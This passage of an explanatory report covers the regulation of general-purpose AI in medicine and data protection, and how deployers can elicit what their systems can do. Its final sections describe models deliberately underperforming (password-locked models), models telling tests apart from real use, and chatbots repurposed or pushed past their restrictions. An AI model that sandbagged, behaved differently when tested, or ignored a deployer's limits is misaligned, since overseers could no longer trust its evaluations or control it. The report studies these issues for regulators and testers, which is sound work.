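The models gave more device-like advice in response to a plain question about an emergency than to the plea designed to extract it. Llama-3's better figures may be partly due to a filter. In four of its 25 replies on preventive care, it began to give device-like advice and then replaced the text with an apology, which looks more like the result of a separate check than of the model following its instructions.

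It is less clear that the models did anything medically wrong. Much of the advice was what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance, starting CPR or giving naloxone for an overdose. Some, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was only for trained staff. Weissman and colleagues judged all of it clinically appropriate, although their table shows Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose, which is not standard first aid for any of them. The table may contain an error. Either way, a model that obeyed its instructions would have withheld useful advice from someone with a dying patient, which few people would want.

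*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* appeared in npj Digital Medicine in March 2025. Its percentages describe two models that are now more than two years old, tested with one wording of the instructions, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on newer models. The legal standard has changed less than the technology. The January 2026 guidance is more permissive about single recommendations, but it still excludes urgent decisions, so most of the emergency advice would probably count as device-like today.

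The experiment measured what the models wrote, not what their makers intended. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, which summarises the study, says that such tools would likely be devices if companies marketed them for clinical decisions. The researchers suggested that the FDA might one day authorise a model for "generalized" decision support rather than for one condition, or vet the company instead of each product. They conceded that nobody yet knows how best to assess the safety of a tool with such broad uses.

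### Is ChatGPT Health already a device?

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, a day after the FDA first issued its guidance, and said the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." Users can connect their medical records, wearable devices and wellness apps, and the product can analyse test results but does not give formal diagnoses, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026). OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to a Reuters report relayed in HMP Global's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health*.

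Martin and Peile think that it is a medical device all the same. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and from how people use it, as well as from the maker's claims.
2. People will use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor about a cough or a mark on the skin, and OpenAI knows that users ask health questions.
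3. OpenAI could have built in restrictions that prevent this. If it left them out, that was a design choice.
4. The design therefore shows an intention that people use the product for diagnosis.

Step 3 gives weak support for step 4 because failing to prevent a use is different from intending it, as Dessislava Savova argued about general-purpose systems under the AI Act. If a lack of restrictions were enough to make a product a medical device, the ordinary version of ChatGPT would be one too, and perhaps Google's search engine, since people type symptoms into both. The evidence for step 3 is also thin. The Petrie-Flom Center article observes that OpenAI's advertisements do not mention safeguards, but the product may still have them.

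A better argument would start from what OpenAI openly offers. Explaining a person's test results using their medical records is much closer to a clinical service than answering a general question about cholesterol. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explored a similar case at a workshop in February 2026. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes Nu, a language-model health coach that the company Numan presents as a wellness tool. Numan planned to add personalised explanations of blood tests. Participants thought Nu might approach the legal boundary once it interpreted a user's own medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition.

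The workshop's participants also thought that a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was insufficient, and that a product's actual functions and risks should decide its status. They considered "You have this disease" to be medical advice, but not "You may have this disease". They could not say whether telling a user that she is anaemic, rather than low in iron, is a direct diagnosis. A language model could easily use both phrasings in consecutive replies, so a test based on phrasing would be hard to apply. The workshop's conclusions concern British law and are not MHRA policy, but they show how specialists reacted to a product much like OpenAI's.

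The FDA has shown little interest in regulating software that only supplies information, such as ChatGPT and Google. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told Fox News that the agency would not try to "outrun that lion" and should promote such products while guarding against major safety concerns (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). His statement concerns enforcement and does not change the definition of a device, so a later commissioner could take a different view without any new law.

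A reasonable argument for leaving these products unregulated is that many people who ask a chatbot about a cough would otherwise ask nobody. Martin and Peile see the same people as a reason to regulate. They argue that people who cannot easily afford a doctor are more likely to describe their symptoms in ways that lead to wrong answers, and have a financial reason to believe false reassurance. Participants in the MHRA's workshop warned that if the maker of a regulated tool restricts it heavily, patients may simply go to a general chatbot without those restrictions. They said unregulated models should stop giving medical advice altogether, which seems unlikely while hundreds of millions of people ask for it.

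On the law alone, it seems plausible that ChatGPT Health is a medical device when it interprets a user's test results, but the case looks weak for any use that OpenAI merely fails to block.

### How UpDoc computes an insulin dose

On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a conversational product that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring medical software to market. UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. In this case, the existing device was d-Nav, an earlier insulin management system.

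The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a system that works like this:

1. A clinician enters a treatment plan through a web portal. It sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them, the target for blood glucose, and what to do about high or low readings that are not emergencies.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by speaking, typing or connecting a meter.
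3. UpDoc's cloud software computes the next insulin instruction from the clinician's settings.
4. The patient receives the instruction in a mobile app.

The cloud software has two parts, a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. The summary does not explicitly state which one computes the dose, but it requires future changes to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Innolitics describes the result as conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside. If that description is right, a patient who persuades the conversational part that he needs more insulin should still get the same dose, because that part does not compute it.

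An error in the conversation could still affect the dose. If a patient says her reading was 115 and the software records it as 150, the Clinical Service will correctly calculate the dose for 150. The clinician's maximum limits the resulting harm but does not prevent it.

The FDA's public summary includes little information about how well UpDoc handles conversation. It lists both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies" as "Not applicable". It does describe usability studies in which representative patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks safely, and software documentation that covered requirements, risk analysis, cybersecurity, and testing across the use scenarios the company anticipated. But it has no figures for how accurately the Conversation Service records what patients say, and no description of how the service responds when someone mentions chest pain or asks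 about another drug. UpDoc may well have covered such tests in the documents it gave the FDA.

The summary also does not mention language models or generative AI. Innolitics treats UpDoc as a cleared product with a language model in it, while MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". Both accounts could be right if the FDA regards the dose calculation as the medical function.

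The clearance also includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company make agreed kinds of changes without a new submission. Under the plan, UpDoc may add new insulin products, voice commands, and languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. The plan requires a 100% pass rate in automated software tests and an exact match between imported and manually entered data. The conversation itself is assessed through expert review and usability evaluations, and the summary sets no standard for how well UpDoc must understand a patient in a new language.

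### Prescriptions by AI in Utah

Doctronic, an AI service, renews patients' prescriptions in Utah. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) reports that the FDA had not moved to regulate or stop Doctronic, largely because the agency does not regulate the practice of medicine. The article supports this approach, noting that refills cost $4 and could become cheaper.

A refill repeats a choice of drug that somebody has already made. Suppose a service chose new acne treatments itself, but only from a short list of creams. With UpDoc, a clinician sets the limits for each patient and the software does arithmetic within them. The acne service's limits would have to come from the list and from any physicians who reviewed its choices. The list would rule out whole classes of harm, since nobody could get the system to prescribe an opioid that is not on it. But it could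 not ensure that the patient has acne rather than another rash. That risk may be tolerable with skin creams, but a short list of insulin doses would be much less reassuring.

Software that selects a treatment for a patient fits the federal definition of a device, though one could equally call its work the practice of medicine. Practising medicine was easier to distinguish from selling a device when only people could practise medicine. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts now doubt how far the FDA's authority extends over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

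### The FDA's discussion paper

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper the FDA published on 18 August 2026, describes how the agency might evaluate these devices. It is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. The agency wrote it mainly because traditional evaluation tests a representative sample of inputs and outputs, and for generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The discussion paper also lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use among the risks.

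The paper proposes rating the risk of each software function on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, with levels rising from offering information to directing the user, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. In the paper's examples, as reported by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital carries a lot, even though both only offer information. Prescribing antibiotics without supervision for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

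The FDA would judge how directive a chatbot's answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not change the judgment. It might rate a function for patients as riskier than the same function for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. It would also assess whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions. It would count sending everyone to the emergency department as a failure.

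These ideas would make OpenAI's disclaimer count for little once the FDA had decided that ChatGPT Health was a device, but they do not help the FDA make that decision. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that the FDA's discussion paper does not explain which functions are devices or how the risk scales relate to the existing device classes. The scales are also hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because they apply to functions and it has no fixed list of them. It may explain a cholesterol result in one message and advise on stopping a statin in the next, so somebody has to decide which functions the product has before anyone can rate them.

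For testing, the FDA borrows from the way the medical profession assesses doctors. No examiner tests a doctor on every patient she might meet, and the paper suggests that devices with open-ended inputs could likewise show general competence. The FDA would evaluate the finished device as people will use it, and not the underlying model alone. That is sensible, since a system prompt or a filter can change a model's behaviour considerably. The assessment would have two stages:

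- **Benchmarking**, without patients, would cover up to ten areas, including clinical knowledge, recognition of emergencies and performance across different groups of people. One area is whether the device stays within its scope under hostile prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations. A device that refuses too much would also do badly.
- **Clinical confirmation** could mean running the device on past cases, letting it work unseen alongside real care, using actors as patients, having clinicians judge its answers, or conducting a prospective study. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence.

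The comparison with doctors has limits, because examiners can assume that a doctor who handles a hard case well will manage an easier one, but that assumption is less safe for a language model. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) makes the more practical objection that a device's pass mark should come from its design requirements, and that the paper does not discuss how to write those for a product whose outputs vary. She thinks this question should have come first.

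The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports the idea and proposed something similar to the agency in 2024. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model at one moment, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA's device centre has offered this kind of bargain before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to honour it.

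The last proposal would let a model developer voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on its model, covering matters such as its architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care and promises to give notice of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file, with permission, without seeing its contents. This would ease a problem that also arises under the AI Act, where a company can be responsible for a system built on a model that it cannot inspect. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", so it is hard to say how many would take part.

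The paper attracted more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA not to apply them to software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. Binding answers may take a while. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance years later.

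### Risk management under the EU Medical Device Regulation

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers software with a medical purpose, and if an outside body has to assess the software, the AI Act's high-risk rules will also apply. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* notes that consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not carry the CE mark of an assessed medical device. A company that wants to sell a language model as a medical device must manage the model's risks, and under the regulation this work should start from the intended use.

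A medical-device manufacturer first defines the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, then estimates and reduces the risks of that use, and then monitors the device on the market. Each stage depends on the one before. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that this sequence fails for large language models. Their example is a model that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 for suspected lung cancer. The doctor uploads an X-ray and notes, and asks for a report.

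Another doctor asks the same tool to rule out a lung abscess, and the model answers using what it has learned about other lung diseases. Onitiu and colleagues say that this gives the tool a new intended use. That seems to go too far, because the manufacturer states the intended use and a doctor's question cannot change it. Foreseeable misuse is a better description. The manufacturer still has to foresee such questions, though, which is difficult because there is no limit to what doctors might ask.

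Estimating the risks is no easier. The tool might sometimes invent symptoms of pneumonia that are not in the patient's notes. A manufacturer normally multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity, but nobody can say how often this will happen across every possible question. The usual fallback is to rank the fault by severity alone. Assuming the worst case makes the tool look too unreliable to sell, while treating invention as a minor quirk of language models underestimates the danger. Further training may not resolve this. Experts can teach the model to avoid plainly false statements, but a description of pneumonia may be accurate and still not apply to the patient. Extra training on lung infections also makes the tool better at tasks outside its stated purpose.

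The regulation's system for monitoring devices on the market has a similar gap. It concentrates on malfunctions and serious injuries, and a model that gives a fluent answer to the wrong question has not obviously malfunctioned.

Onitiu and colleagues propose that manufacturers reverse the usual order and study the model before settling its intended use. Manufacturers would first explore what the model can do within a type of task, such as answering questions, and then establish which questions it handles safely, how doctors need to phrase them, and which risks remain after training. The other stages of risk management would stay, and manufacturers could narrow the stated use in response to findings at each stage.

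This is a sound way to avoid promising more than a tool can do. It is less helpful for deciding what the tool should not do, because "answering questions" is a very broad category. The method also depends on information from further up the supply chain. Many openly available models would count as "software of unknown provenance", a term from the technical standards for parts that somebody else developed, and the manufacturer has to analyse the risks of such parts. Onitiu and colleagues therefore call for new documentation duties for model suppliers.

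## What does data protection law require when the purpose is open-ended?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation has to state what it wants personal data for before it collects any. This is hard for the developer of a general-purpose model, because the developer may train it on millions of people's words without knowing whether customers will use it to teach maths or collect debts. Regulators in Britain and the EU still expect the developer to state a purpose, though they accept less detail from it than from the company that later builds a product. But once a model counts as anonymous, the purpose for which the data was collected may no longer restrict how anyone uses the model.

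### The compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR forbids only incompatible reuse, so an organisation can use data for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists what it should consider:

- any link between the two purposes
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, such as whether it concerns health
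- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The organisation can skip the test if people consent to the new purpose, or if certain laws provide for the reuse. It also needs a legal basis for everything it does with the data. AI developers often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires that the processing is necessary for a real and lawful interest and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

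Organisations apply the compatibility test themselves. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call its criteria "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary". They add that the original purpose fades when data is reused several times, because each new use only has to be compatible with that purpose, not identical to it.

### Training, adapting and deploying

Suppose an electricity supplier has ten years of customers' emails and wants to use them for AI.

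The supplier could offer the emails to a developer to train a general model. The supplier's customers wrote to sort out their bills, which has little to do with training a model that writes poems and computer code. Few would expect this use, and some emails mention illness or debt. Removing names would help, but the supplier would probably still fail the test.

A developer that scrapes public web pages is in a different position because it collects the data for training from the outset, so it mainly has to justify the collection. It faces the compatibility test when it reuses the dataset for a second model. *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a consultation by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, identifies people's reasonable expectations when the processing began as a key factor. The regulator suggests that developers with no direct relationship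 with those people could run public information campaigns. But a campaign that starts years after the scraping cannot change what people expected when their data was collected.

The supplier could instead fine-tune an existing model, training it a little further on the emails so that it drafts replies to complaints. This new purpose is probably compatible with the original one, because it is close to the reason customers wrote in and the consequences for them are small. Using the same emails to predict who will miss a payment would be much harder to defend as compatible.

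When a customer asks a supplier's deployed chatbot about a bill, the supplier uses her message for the purpose she sent it for, so it is not reusing her data. If it keeps the transcript to train the next version, it is using her data for a new purpose.

### How specific a purpose has to be

The ICO regards collecting scraped data, developing a model and building an application as separate purposes, even if one company does all three. It warns that a developer will struggle to justify a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model", because such a purpose does not explain why the developer needs any particular type of data. It accepts that purposes are harder to define in the early stages, but expects developers to consider what kinds of product the model could lead to and what functions it will have. A company that builds an application can and should define its purpose more precisely.

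The law firm Cripps objected that the conventional way of applying purpose limitation cannot work for generative AI, because nobody can specify in advance how a model will respond to unpredictable requests. This objection seems to overstate what the rule requires, since a developer can explain why it needs a set of forum posts without predicting every answer the model will give. SCL's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024) reports that the regulator did not change its position on purpose limitation after the consultation.

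The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, takes a similar but looser view. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) tells authorities to expect "a certain degree of detail" at each stage of development. This might include the type of model, its expected functions, and whether the developer plans to sell it or use it internally. Unlike the ICO, the board does not treat development and deployment as separate purposes in every case. It also expressly leaves out the compatibility test, so the opinion gives little help to a company that wants to reuse old data.

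Under either approach, the purpose "to train a language model that drafts and summarises text, for sale to businesses" might well be specific enough for the training stage, but it would also cover a very wide range of products. At this stage, purpose limitation requires a developer to explain its purpose and leave out data it does not need, but it hardly limits what the model can later do.

The board addressed open-ended models more directly in July 2026, when it adopted draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI (EDPB, 2026). *Caught in the web*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, says the guidelines explain how a developer can describe its legitimate interest in a general-purpose model before anyone has decided on the end use. Developers would still have to comply with purpose limitation and collect only the data they need for training, according to IAPP's *EDPB discusses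 focuses in draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines*.

### Reforms in Britain and the EU

Britain has loosened its purpose limitation rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced new purposes that count as compatible with the one for which the data was collected, and the ICO has revised its guidance to explain them, according to RPC's *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026).

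EU legislators are still negotiating the data part of the Digital Omnibus, although the AI part postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. Under the Commission's proposal, the GDPR would state that reusing data for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose (Taylor Wessing, *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal*, 2025). The Commission's definition of research expressly included commercial research, which could make it easier for AI developers to repurpose personal data for training, according to LexBlog (2025). The presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, later suggested a definition based on principles such as independence, contribution to the public interest and verifiable results.

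The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the position includes a new Article 88bis, which would allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

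noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from a privacy campaign group, says that large technology companies could then use all the personal data they have collected over decades "with virtually no restrictions". That may be fair about the legal basis, but a legal basis does not by itself satisfy the separate rule on purpose. A company that relied on Article 88bis to reuse old chat messages would presumably still have to show that training was compatible with its reason for collecting them, unless the final law provides otherwise.

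### A hospital's model in an insurer's hands

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, describe a case where purpose limitation fails even though everyone complies with it. Researchers at a university hospital train a model to detect depression and anxiety from recordings of psychiatric patients, who volunteered their recordings and medical records to improve diagnosis. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on applicants' phone calls to help decide whom to insure. The table follows the patients' data through a version of this example in which the hospital first collected it for treatment.

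| Step | Does the GDPR apply? | What purpose limitation requires |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital collects records to treat patients | Yes | A stated purpose, here treatment |
| Researchers train the model on the records | Yes, unless the records are already anonymous | Little, because the law presumes that research is compatible |
| The hospital sells the model | Only if the model still contains personal data | A compatibility test if it does, nothing if it does not |
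| The insurer scores applicants | Yes, to the applicants' data | A stated purpose for the applicants' data, whatever the patients agreed to |

According to an EDPB factsheet (2026), an organisation can reuse data for scientific research without the standard compatibility test, though it still needs a legal basis and safeguards. If it does not yet know its exact aims when it collects the data, it can ask for "broad consent" to an area of research. Sidley's *Scientific Research and the GDPR* (2026) notes that this presumption of compatibility covers only genuine research, so the hospital could not use it to justify reusing the data for insurance. The guidelines behind the factsheet are a draft, and Inside Privacy's *New EDPB guidelines on the use of personal data in scientific research* (2026) points out that they do not cover other laws on research or health data, which may be stricter.

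How the law treats the sale depends largely on whether the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board considers that a model trained on personal data may still contain some of it in its parameters, so authorities should decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting a person's data directly from it, or of obtaining the data through queries, must be insignificant for everyone in the training set, given all the means that anybody is reasonably likely to use. One known attack, membership inference, tries to determine whether a particular person's data was in the training set. A successful attack on this model would reveal that the person had been a psychiatric patient.

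If the model is not anonymous, the hospital would almost certainly fail the compatibility test. Insurance pricing has no real link to improving diagnosis, the patients shared their information in confidence with a hospital, and psychiatric records are among the most sensitive kinds of data. The fourth factor, consequences for the patients, fits the case badly because the people most likely to lose out are the insurer's applicants, who may never have been patients at the hospital.

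If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict the sale. The hospital could also give the insurer the anonymised records to train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, a large collection of health data for research, which shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

The same records can also be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for the insurer. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it, a view the EU's Court of Justice has endorsed. If the hospital replaced names with codes and kept the key, it would still have to justify handing the records over, but the insurer might have no GDPR duties towards the patients. The Commission proposed writing this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the member states preferred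 to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

The GDPR applies again when the insurer scores an applicant by analysing her voice, because it is processing her personal data and inferring something about her health. The insurer would probably ask for her consent. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think this protects her very little in practice, since refusing means losing the chance of insurance. She could argue that her consent is invalid because it was not freely given, but she would first have to know about the model. The insurer might use the prediction only as one step in a larger calculation and never store it.

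It would not help her either if the hospital had trained the model unlawfully. The board says that if a developer breaks the law in training a model and then makes the model truly anonymous, the breach should not affect whether later use is lawful. An authority could still fine the hospital, or order it to delete the data or even the model.

### Binding the model to a purpose

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose to close this gap by attaching the purpose to the model itself, whether or not it contains personal data. An organisation could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected, and anyone who trained a model would have to prove what those purposes were. The insurer could then use neither the hospital's model nor its anonymised records, even as one component of a larger system.

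The organisation that trains the model would declare its purpose beforehand, for example "medical care". It would also have to assess other possible uses of the model, including unintended ones. If it found a high-risk use, such as one in Annex III of the AI Act, it would have to register the model in a public database. It would also have to register models that could affect a great many people, for example through office software, and powerful open-source models, which anyone can download.

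A later user could modify or republish the model but would remain bound by its declared purpose. The developer would need the authority's permission before releasing a registered model as open source. The authority could instead require "hosted access", in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets approved users send it requests. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest the Commission's AI Office as the supervisor.

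The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the original purpose of any personal data they train on, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier observe that nothing in the Act requires the system's purpose to be compatible with that original purpose.

### The proposal applied to general-purpose models

The proposal suits the hospital's model, which has one sensitive source of data and one obvious use. It is much harder to apply to a language model trained on billions of web pages. If "the purposes for which the training data was collected" means the developer's reasons for scraping the pages, a developer that scraped them to build a general-purpose model already satisfies the rule. If it means the original reasons for publishing them, a model trained on recipes, court judgments and forum posts about divorce may have no permitted purpose, since no single purpose fits them all. Mühlhoff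 and Ruschemeier sometimes require only that the new purpose be compatible with the old one, which would soften the rule but bring back the vague test they criticise in the GDPR.

A developer could also declare a purpose so broad that it excludes nothing. "Assisting people with text and speech" would cover both the insurer's phone calls and a doctor's notes. The article's January 2024 preprint does not answer this objection directly, but parts of the proposal bear on it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier warn that providers may misstate a purpose to avoid regulation, and they want a supervisory authority to determine the purpose from a system's potential uses instead of leaving it to the provider alone. Because the risk assessment includes unintended uses, a developer could not avoid registration by wording its purpose carefully. Registration would let the public know which powerful models exist,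 but it would not stop the insurer from using one whose registered purpose really is general.

If a developer instead declared a narrow purpose, such as "drafting business emails", a customer who used the model to translate a menu would break the rule, and the developer could no longer sell a general-purpose product. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier defend their proposal against a related objection, that purpose limitation holds back research and open source. They reply that it lets developers publish models and only regulates how others use them, and that patients will share data more willingly if they trust that it will be used only for its stated purpose. This reply is persuasive for medical research, but it does not help a company whose customers pay for a model with no fixed purpose.

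Breaches would be difficult to detect in either case. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that open-source models are hard to control or recall once people have downloaded them, so they favour hosted access for risky models. Hosted access could work for the hospital, which would have few users and would notice if one was an insurer. The host of a general-purpose model may have millions of users, and a request to describe a caller's mood could come from a psychiatrist, a call-centre trainer or an insurer. The authority could inspect the insurer itself, but would first need a reason to suspect the company. In June 2025 Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier were still developing the criteria for registering, monitoring and restricting purposes, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's talk announcement, *Updating purpose limitation for AI*.

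## How can a deployer find out and record what else its system can do?

Much of the law described so far assumes that someone knows what a system can do besides its stated job. The European Commission's draft guidelines would have authorities ask which high-risk tasks a broadly marketed assistant can perform, and medical device makers have to foresee how doctors might misuse their products. A deployer can never list everything its system can do, but it can decide which abilities could do serious damage in its own setting, test for those, and record the results along with how hard the testers tried.

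### Starting from the harm

A deployer can't list everything its system can do, partly because capabilities combine. A model that can explain mortgages, write for children and speak Portuguese can probably explain a mortgage to a Portuguese-speaking child, though nobody would think to list that. Fifty subjects, twenty kinds of task and thirty languages make 30,000 combinations, not counting different wordings of the same question.

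Results also depend on how people test. A model may fail a task when a tester asks once, then succeed when the tester supplies an example or lets it search the web. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that if a paper doesn't say how testers elicited a model's performance, its claim about what the model can do is only a claim about one testing configuration.

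A bank would have no use for most of the list anyway, since it hardly matters whether its chatbot can write a sonnet. It can start from harms instead and work backwards:

1. Decide who could get hurt and how. For example, a customer could lose her savings on a bad investment.
2. Work out what the system would have to do to cause that harm. Here, it would have to recommend a particular investment.
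3. Write requests that might produce such a recommendation, using real chats and complaints where possible.
4. Send the requests to the model without its restrictions, to learn whether it can do this at all.
5. Send them to the finished system, to learn how often it still does.

Step 4 is useful to a bank even though its customers only see the finished system. If the finished system never recommends an investment, the restrictions may be working or the test requests may be poor. If the same requests do get recommendations from the unrestricted model, poor requests become a much less likely explanation.

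This method misses any harm that nobody thinks of. For example, few people at Woolworths would have listed "talks about its mother" as a risk of a supermarket assistant. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of real conversations and add whatever worries them to the tests.

### How hard to try

To elicit a capability, a deployer starts with an ordinary question and adds effort in stages. Most deployers send requests to a model that runs on somebody else's computers, and that access is enough for most stages. The examples below concern a bank that wants to know whether its model can recommend investments.

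| Stage | What the tester does | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Asks which fund to buy with €10,000 | Anyone who can use the chatbot |
| Better prompts and examples | Poses as a trainee adviser, or supplies two model answers first | Anyone who can use the chatbot |
| More attempts | Repeats or rewords the request, or asks for a better answer | Anyone, within the usage limits |
| Added tools | Connects the model to fund prices and a calculator | A company with paid access to the model |
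| Further training | Trains the model on examples of good financial advice | The model developer, or a customer if the developer sells training or lets people download the model |

A better prompt helps some models more than others. *Humains-Junior* (2025) reports a small test in which four models answered factual questions with and without the same structured prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 85.3%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 74.3% to 74.0%. These are old models, but the difference is a good reason to try several prompts before deciding that a model can't do something.

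The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how extra attempts affect models' scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six OpenAI and Anthropic models submit answers repeatedly to five sets of difficult problems. Scores rose from the first submission by 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and by 17.3 points on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The gains on the two software benchmarks and the medical one were between these figures.

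Larger token budgets had a more uneven effect. Going well beyond the usual budget added about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, though the gain varied widely between models. It added 1.3 points or less on the other three benchmarks. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a tester who gives each new model the same small budget may increasingly underestimate what it can do.

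These scores count a problem as solved if any submission was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowers the scores on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on the medical one, where models sometimes found a good answer and then abandoned it. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, compared with 9.3 points when it wasn't.

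Extra attempts therefore help some users of a bank's chatbot more than others. A fraudster who asks for five versions of a fake security alert can pick the most convincing one, but a customer who asks the same tax question five times can't tell which answer is right.

Tools and other scaffolding can greatly change what a system can do without any change to the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-mini built a scaffold for itself that raised its accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points on questions about what other people believe. Scaffolds that stronger models built for it worked even better. A summary by the trade body techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, notes that search and code execution make AI agents increasingly useful for parts of biological design.

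Further training can reveal abilities that no prompt has brought out. Researchers have tested this by building "password-locked" models, which imitate a much weaker model unless the request contains a password. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper that reviews those experiments, reports that training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability without the password. Another technique adds random noise to the model. A model already performing at its full ability gets steadily worse as the noise grows, but one that deliberately underperforms may improve, probably because the noise disrupts whatever was suppressing its ability. Both techniques need access that an ordinary paying customer usually lacks.

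A bank doesn't need to retrain the model to learn what its customers could get from the chatbot, because customers can't retrain it. They can reword and repeat requests, and sometimes add outside tools. Gizmodo reports that Rob Dezendorf built a coding tool on top of Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper. Tests that include rewording, repetition and added tools therefore roughly match what a determined user would try. If the bank trains the model further, it should repeat all its tests afterwards, because training can add abilities and weaken refusals.

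Paid access has two other limits. A bank usually can't test a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, as the developer can. A bank that buys a finished assistant from another company may also have no access to the underlying model, and would then have to ask that company to run step 4.

### When a model recognises a test

Test results may not show how a model behaves with customers, because models can often tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical detector could use the internal activity of each of six models to distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts at rates well above chance.

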